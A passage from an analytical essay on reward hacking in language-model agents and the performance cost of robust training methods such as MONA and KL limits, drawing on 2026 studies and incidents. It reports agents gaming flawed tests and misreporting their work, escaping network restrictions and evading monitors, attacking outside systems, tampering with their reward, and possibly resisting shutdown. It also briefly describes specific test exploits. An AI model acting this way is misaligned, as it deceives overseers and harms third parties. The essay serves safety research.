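These networks started with no knowledge, so their size mainly limited how complex a policy they could learn. A language model, by contrast, may already contain information about an exploit before training begins. Pan and colleagues also tested no robust training methods, although using a smaller network is a crude one. In the traffic simulation, the smaller network earned less measured reward but produced shorter journeys, so using it improved true performance.

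Three studies from 2026 trained language models of several sizes, and their results conflict. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Before this training, all four models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap, so the training produced the gap.

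In the Absent Supervisor environment, a short path crosses a tile where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score, which represents true performance, always deducts those points. The two smallest models ended with a hidden score near zero and a much higher reward. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrowing at the largest size, but it is about 15 points at both sizes in these rounded figures. The increase in both the reward and the hidden score is clearer.

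Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no difference in the Boat Race environment, where the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is meant to complete laps. Models of both sizes learned to step back and forth over one tile, and ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have yielded about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid finds a rewarding shortcut at once, and training reinforces it before the model has tried anything better. The outcome stayed the same with finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, or a bonus for randomness. The result is tentative because the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments stopped before converging. The prompts also left out the goal, so an agent had little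 way of knowing the designer objected to the shortcut.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found much more hacking in larger models. They trained Qwen models on programming-contest problems with an incomplete test suite that left three exploits open. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any value, exit early with a success signal, or add a file that changes how the tests run. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of a complete suite. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

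Three model sizes are too few to establish the threshold the paper describes, above which hacking becomes visible. The hack rate rises by about 18 percentage points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models and by 17 between the two larger ones, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 7-billion-parameter results match those the paper gives elsewhere for a base model, while the 14-billion-parameter results match its main run, which started from a model already tuned to follow instructions. If the two sizes did start from different kinds of model, some of the increase may come from that tuning.

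In the more informative part of the study, Beigi and colleagues showed each model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and by what mechanism. At the end of training, the smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the hacks, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger two. This fits the claim that more capable models are better at finding what a grader misses. For the size comparison, Beigi and colleagues report how often each model hacked, but not how well each would have done under a more robust method.

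Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A weaker reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals, while a better one also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer. A model with 235 billion parameters judged the results.

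| Parameters | Hacks, weaker reward | Hacks, better reward | Answers worse than before RL, better reward | Average change in quality, better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Hacking under the weaker reward more than halved as the models grew, but the largest model still gave worse answers than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. Only 18.3% of its answers counted as hacks, so more than a third of all its answers got worse without being hacks. The hack rate therefore overstates how much scale helped.

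These results also allow a rough estimate of how switching to a better reward affects true performance. On the judge's ten-point scale, the weaker reward changed average quality by −0.98 at 2 billion parameters and −0.64 at 32 billion. Switching to the better reward therefore gained 1.19 points for the smallest model and 0.86 for the largest, so the benefit shrank by a little over a quarter. This estimate doesn't test the argument that the loss grows with capability, because a better reward corrects the grader's mistakes without ruling out unfamiliar strategies. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents and may have shared some of their weaknesses.

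A remedy can also stop working on larger models. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when its input changes slightly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), such methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they reduced it in none of ten runs, and hacking rose by 23% on average. The paper's tentative explanation is that larger models hack more coherently, so the hack survives the changes in input. A designer who tested these methods only on the smaller models would have learned little about their effect on the larger one.

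### Longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on task length. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests (59 on average) that each check one feature. Hidden tests (93 on average) check those features in combination. For an SQL database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test may use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes every test, so a correct solution should show no gap between its visible and hidden test scores.

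Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, about 2,000 times in total. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and ran the visible tests after each step. Nearly every combination of agent and search method scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores that one run in ten exceeded (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract says 28). The largest gap was 21 points for code under 10,000 lines and 100 points for code over 25,000 lines.

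Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Only eight tasks are in the longest group, and some have few hidden tests. The SQL database has 11 hidden tests, so one failure moves its score by 9 points. Agents had ten minutes per step for most tasks regardless of length, and twenty for compilers, so they had far less time for each line of a large program.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had introduced, a mistake an honest programmer could also make. The trend with length therefore reflects both hacking and the difficulty of building large programs.

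The same ambiguity affects their finding that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. All the models had nearly the same visible score, so a smaller gap means a higher hidden score. The finding is good evidence that stronger models write better software, but much weaker evidence that they are less inclined to hack.

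The agents searched against the visible tests but did not train on them, so the models never changed. Training could widen the gap by making a hack that worked on one task more likely on the next. It could also narrow the gap if the visible tests mostly rewarded sound design.

### More optimisation

Studies that follow one agent over time avoid the problem of comparing different models. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Stopping at step 100 would have given a pass rate on the complete tests 37 points higher than training to the end. In this run, the advantage of stopping early grew steadily with further optimisation.

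Earlier training on flawed tests also had a lasting effect. Beigi and colleagues took a copy of this model that hacked in 40% of attempts and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, which cut hacking to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, the model was hacking regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead closed two of the three exploits, the model switched to the third. A low hack rate after a repair is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave under the next flawed reward.

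Search has similar effects without any training. On *SpecBench*'s C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Across all tasks, more search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often widened.

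*SpecBench* includes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents sped up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the piece alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of this rise is automatic, since a task can count only after the agent has improved its visible score. The share probably also overstates hacking, because an honest improvement to one small piece may make no measurable difference to the whole.

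Pan and colleagues found that model size and training time can have different effects. In the Atari game, a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. When they trained an agent on such a reward for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

### A supervisor that falls behind

In the studies of model size, the grader stays the same while the model grows, so the model's capability and the gap between it and its supervisor increase together. Separating the two requires changing the supervisor while keeping the agent fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues did this by training the same model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and the weak judge awarded far more false credit.

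Zhao and colleagues changed the visible tests instead, adding some that combine features. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent could already build the combinations but the original tests gave it no reason to. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Yao and colleagues also found that an extra check can do harm. Rewarding answers that mentioned the right objects in an image raised hacking by 2 to 3 points at every model size, because a model can mention an object without using the image.

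Close human supervision may keep the gap small even on a very long task. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance, using a suite of over 900 test programs. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs without an error, which the suite never checked for. This is only one program, and far more work went into it than into the others, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

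Pan and colleagues also tried using a small trusted policy to supervise larger ones, with detectors that flagged a large policy when its actions differed too much from those of the trusted policy. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. These detectors would also flag a large policy whose actions differed because it had found a better strategy.

### Why comparisons between models mislead

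Models of different sizes usually differ in their training too, and training can matter more than size. Çağatan and Zhao tested two versions of Qwen3, both with 235 billion parameters, on the boat race without training them on it. The version trained to reason at length completed laps and had a hidden score of 48, while the ordinary version scored −9. The ordinary version did no better when allowed to write as much text, and telling it to complete laps raised its score only to 22.

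Whether larger models seem to hack less can depend on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues tested three algorithms with an extreme reward function that gave credit only for one exact refusal phrase. With DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, but with RLOO it stayed at 67 to 68%.

Comparisons between commercial models have the same problem, because their developers may have trained some of them specifically not to hack. This may be why stronger models had smaller gaps on *SpecBench* while METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any earlier public model it had tested the same way.

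A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent and does the right thing by mistake. In another gridworld, the designer doesn't want the agent to avoid a tile that may switch it off. The reasoning version of Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. A model that understood the tile might well behave worse.

### An experiment that would settle it

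A direct test would use five models from one family, for example from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that their developer trained on the same data in the same way. At each size, researchers would train four agents on the same programming tasks. Three would train on the same flawed tests, one with ordinary RL, one with a KL limit and one with MONA, and the fourth would train on a complete test suite. The complete suite would also measure every agent's true performance. The same frozen model would supply the approval for MONA at every size, so that the supervisor does not improve as the agent grows.

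The agent trained on the complete tests shows how much true performance was available at that size, so it separates two losses:

true cost = (available − robust) − (available − ordinary).

The first bracket is the performance lost to the restriction, and the second is the performance lost to hacking. If both losses grew from 5 points to 30 as the models grew, the true net loss from the restriction would stay at zero, although the designer would be much worse off with either method. An experiment that compared only the ordinary and robust agents would not detect this decline.

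The tasks have to include good solutions that the frozen supervisor would mark down, such as a fast algorithm it cannot follow. Otherwise the experiment could not detect the loss of good but unfamiliar solutions, which is the main reason to expect robust methods to give up more true performance as capability grows. The researchers should also tune the strength of each method at each model size, using other tasks, since a KL limit that suits a small model may be needlessly strict for a large one.

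A larger model may learn more from each training step, so agents trained for the same number of steps may not be equally optimised. The researchers should therefore save checkpoints and compare the agents both after the same number of steps and at the same level of reward. To separate the effect of an agent's capability from that of the gap between agent and supervisor, they could repeat the experiment at one agent size with supervisors of different strengths.

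Detecting a 5-point change in the loss in true performance between two model sizes takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a 5-point loss at one size. If the agents' results differ on 20% of tasks and the errors at the two sizes are independent, this takes roughly 1,250 tasks. Training each of the four methods three times at each of five sizes would take 60 runs, which is expensive but feasible for a large laboratory. The result would apply only to the range of sizes tested, since a sudden change like the one in the traffic simulation could occur just above the largest size tested.

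## Deciding how much performance to give up

A designer usually has to choose a training method long before anyone has run an experiment of that kind. It makes sense to start with the remedies that sacrifice the least performance. A designer who can find and repair the flaw in the reward need not give up any. If that fails, monitoring may catch the agent's harmful actions in time. Methods that restrict the agent come last because they may also rule out good work. The designer has to decide how strict to be only if repair and monitoring are not enough. The exception is a restriction that improves the agent's true performance, as MONA does in the test-driven development task. If a held-out evaluation shows such an improvement, there is little reason to wait.

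### Repairing the reward

Patching means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that training stops reinforcing it. Farquhar and colleagues consider it a reasonable strategy for most current systems, but it works only under four conditions:

- somebody notices the failure
- the designer can find a fix that removes the failure without breaking the agent
- the designer can switch the agent off and replace it with the repaired one
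- all of this happens before the failure does serious damage.

Anthropic met these conditions in February 2026 while training its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began, and changed the training environments (the tasks and their graders) that had taught the behaviour.

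The first condition is the hardest to meet. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for reward hacks, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

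The second condition fails when the agent switches to another exploit, as Beigi and colleagues' model did when they closed two of its three exploits. The third may fail if the agent runs a complex service that cannot easily be handed over, or if a future agent resists being switched off. Whether the fourth holds depends on the task, since a bad software repair can be held for review but an agent that wipes a live database does immediate damage.

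Limiting what the agent can do allows time for a patch. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. Such limits work well when the designer knows which actions are dangerous, but less well for general-purpose agents, which usually have many ways to reach the same result.

### Whether monitoring is enough

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers of current systems to increase monitoring before resorting to MONA. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware in deceptive emails. Even if nobody foresaw this strategy, a basic scanner for malicious code in outgoing messages would probably catch it.

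Monitoring is enough if people can stop or undo the harm after an alert. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. That delay matters little if the agent only queries a chatbot, but would be far too long if it were attacking a hospital's computers. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called for staff to pause any activity that triggers an alert for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

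Agents may also be able to avoid the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

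Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor-based reward with full-horizon training unless the designer can tolerate hidden reasoning. They warn that if the designer feeds the monitor's verdicts back into the reward, the ransomware agent might learn to compress its malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

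Their loan experiment supports this warning less than it first appears to. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL still encoded nationality covertly, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it. The penalty therefore did not teach it to hide the information. Better evidence comes from studies in which penalising a model's reasoning made that reasoning less informative.

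### A break-even calculation

Suppose that patching and monitoring still leave some harmful acts that nobody catches. A robust method would prevent them but would lower true performance by 6 percentage points, and one undetected harmful act costs as much as 100 successes are worth. The break-even rate is

true cost / harm per act = 0.06 / 100 = 0.0006 acts per task.

The method is worth using if it prevents more than 6 harmful acts per 10,000 tasks. If it prevents only half of the agent's harmful acts, it is worth using only if the ordinary agent commits more than 12 per 10,000 tasks.

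The loss of performance is fairly easy to measure. If both agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks and get different results on 20% of them, a measured loss of 6 points has a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 8.7 points. The break-even rate then lies between 3.3 and 8.7 acts in 10,000 tasks.

It is much harder to measure how often the agent does harm. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 5,000 of the ordinary agent's tasks and find no harmful act before they could rule out a rate of 6 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. One harmful act among the 5,000 would raise the upper bound to about 9.5 in 10,000 and leave the question open. The numbers also depend heavily on the stakes:

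| Harm of one act, in successes | Break-even rate | Clean tasks needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 in 10,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 6 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 in 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 6 in 100 million | 50 million |

Reversibility can matter as much as the harm itself. Suppose the designer adds backups and checks that catch nine in ten of the acts that cost 100, and undoing each one costs as much as 2 successes. The average harm falls to

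0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 successes,

and the break-even rate rises from 6 to about 51 in 10,000. An agent that does harm in 20 of every 10,000 tasks would justify the robust method without backups but not with them.

When the harm is very large, no feasible test can settle the matter, so the designer has to rely partly on argument. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. For a coding agent, the argument might be that it works on a copy of the program, has no passwords for live systems, and cannot release a change without human approval. The designer can check each of these claims directly, even though nobody can measure a harm rate of 6 in 100 million. The argument is weaker if one failure could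 defeat several safeguards, for example if the agent could persuade the human reviewer to give it a password.

Averages are also a poor guide when one act could be ruinous. A company can tolerate a few corrupted files a year, but good performance the rest of the time would not make up for losing all its customers' data. It is better then to set a maximum acceptable rate of harm first and choose the best-performing agent that stays below it.

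### Performance and strength of evidence

The choice is usually among more than two agents. Farquhar and colleagues describe the trade-off between novel excellence and evidence of safety as a Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good in both respects and better in one.

This invented example expresses the strength of the evidence as the highest rate of harmful acts that tests and arguments cannot rule out. The last three columns give the value of 10,000 tasks, measured in successes, if the agent does harm at that rate.

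| Option | True performance | Harmful acts not ruled out, per 10,000 tasks | Value if an act costs 1 | Value if an act costs 10 | Value if an act costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 80% | 50 | 7,950 | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| KL limit | 76% | 40 | 7,560 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Five-step horizon | 78% | 20 | 7,780 | 7,600 | 5,800 |
| One-step horizon | 74% | 5 | 7,395 | 7,350 | 6,900 |

The KL limit is not on the frontier, because the five-step horizon performs better and has better evidence. The best choice among the other three depends on the loss from a harmful act. Ordinary RL is best when that loss is 1, the five-step horizon when it is 10, and the one-step horizon when it is 100.

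Better evidence can also replace a restriction. If reviewers found no harmful acts in 5,000 of the ordinary agent's tasks, its upper bound would fall from 50 to 6. Its value at the highest stakes would then be 7,400, more than the one-step agent's. Testing is often a smaller sacrifice than losing 6 points of performance on every future task.

Designers using real methods know few of these numbers. In his interview with Filan, Lindner said that MONA and quantilisation both let a designer trade performance against safety, and that only experiments could show which does it better. To help set the horizon, he recommended testing how well the overseers judge work of different lengths.

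A designer can also choose differently for different tasks. An agent that writes throwaway scripts in a sealed copy of a computer system can train with the full horizon, while one that changes a bank's live records should have a short one. But if both kinds of task train the same model, habits learned on one may carry over to the other. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that could be hacked. In simulated tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model it started from and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Ordinary RL on low-stakes tasks is therefore safe only if their rewards are sound or a separate model handles the high-stakes work.

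### Do current agents need MONA?

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought these systems were weak, people used them in fairly low-stakes ways, and developers could probably detect and patch reward hacks before they caused a catastrophe. They proposed the method early so that it would be better understood when it was needed.

They made an exception for designers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised safety failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They also said that developers of models that seem capable of replicating themselves should assume some important hacks will go undetected or unpatched. In that case, MONA might be necessary, though not sufficient.

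The incidents of 2026 weaken the reasons for the original advice, because the systems involved were neither weak nor reliably monitored. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during similar tests. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

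MONA might not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes that hackable training environments were probably part of the cause, but it also blames the test set-up, because its models had been told they had no internet access when they did. Many hacks in those environments may also have needed only a single step, and MONA does not address single-step hacks. The incidents are good evidence that the stakes have risen, but they give much weaker support to any particular remedy.

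Some object that too little is known about the method to justify its drawbacks. Collecting approval for every step is likely to be expensive. Lindner also told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but did not achieve them, and that nobody would train a coding agent the way their experiment did. Filan remained sceptical that the method works at all. Lindner thinks an agent trained with MONA could still become much better than people at some tasks, perhaps good enough to automate research on AI safety, even if it never matches the best result of ordinary training. That would justify the lost performance if he is right, but the published experiments are too small to establish it.

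Others would rather improve the rewards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers some support. OpenAI built a test from very hard security tasks, in which an agent could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never tried it and still solved some of the tasks. OpenAI credits several changes to training, including more careful and consistent grading, so the effect of better rewards alone is unclear.

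The improvement also seems to have been narrow. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. OpenAI then found that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within its authorised limits. Better rewards are useful, but these results do not suggest they make restrictions unnecessary.

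On balance, the exceptions Farquhar and colleagues made in 2025 now cover many more agents. A developer whose agent has network access, real passwords and long periods without review has good reason to test a shorter horizon. If an agent works in a sealed environment and people review its output before using it, patching and monitoring are still the sensible first choice.

### The alignment tax and competition

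The alignment tax is any performance a developer gives up, and any extra computing, labour or time it uses, to make an agent safer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic's tax included labour, as it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features.

Competition makes it harder for developers to accept lower measured performance. Customers often compare agents by benchmark scores, which may share the flaws of the training reward. A robust method that lowers measured performance but raises true performance could then make a better product look worse. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by publishing results from evaluations that are hard to hack.

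Developers also bear the whole loss in performance, while much of the harm falls on other people. In the break-even example, suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from each act. Each act is then as bad for the developer as losing 10 successes instead of 100, so the robust method benefits the developer only if it prevents more than 60 acts in 10,000 tasks. For society as a whole, the threshold is 6. Between those two rates, a developer who considers only its own interests will reject the robust method even though society would be better off with it. Legal liability or regulation could correct this.

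Commitments made in advance can help. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But such commitments can give way under pressure. Anthropic has always warned in its equivalent policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers do not adhere to similar ones. It now distinguishes between a company slowing itself down and the whole industry doing so, and wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for the latter.

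Competition did not prevent short pauses in 2026. Two leading developers, OpenAI and then its rival Anthropic, each disclosed one (Nolan, 2026). Both had just had embarrassing public incidents, which probably made pausing easier. But public pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic made smaller sacrifices in February and April, before those incidents.

### What developers gave up in 2026

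The developers' own posts describe most of these decisions. The dates for OpenAI's September pause come from The Straits Times and Mint, and the account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from press reports.

| Decision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of Mythos Preview's training | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its production training environments | About a month from April |
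| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after the September incident | Until 1 October |
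| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled |

OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Neither company has said how much performance it lost, and a pause does not necessarily reduce performance permanently.

Pausing training does not change the policy or the reward, so if training resumes unchanged, it will reinforce the same hacks. Much of the work during these pauses went into isolation and monitoring, which limit the damage an agent can do but do not change what it learns. OpenAI also barred internet access before it resumed training in October. Both companies changed their training too. Anthropic repaired flawed environments, and OpenAI improved its reward models and applied its alignment training at more stages. Those changes can make hacking less likely, and their effect on performance would remain after the delay ended. Neither company's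 posts mention shortening the optimisation horizon.

OpenAI was choosing between two existing agents when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

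OpenAI kept the older model, giving up the new one's extra persistence until it can train a better replacement. It plans to investigate what went wrong and continue refining the underlying model. If OpenAI adjusts the model until it passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the company will need new tests before deciding whether to release the result.
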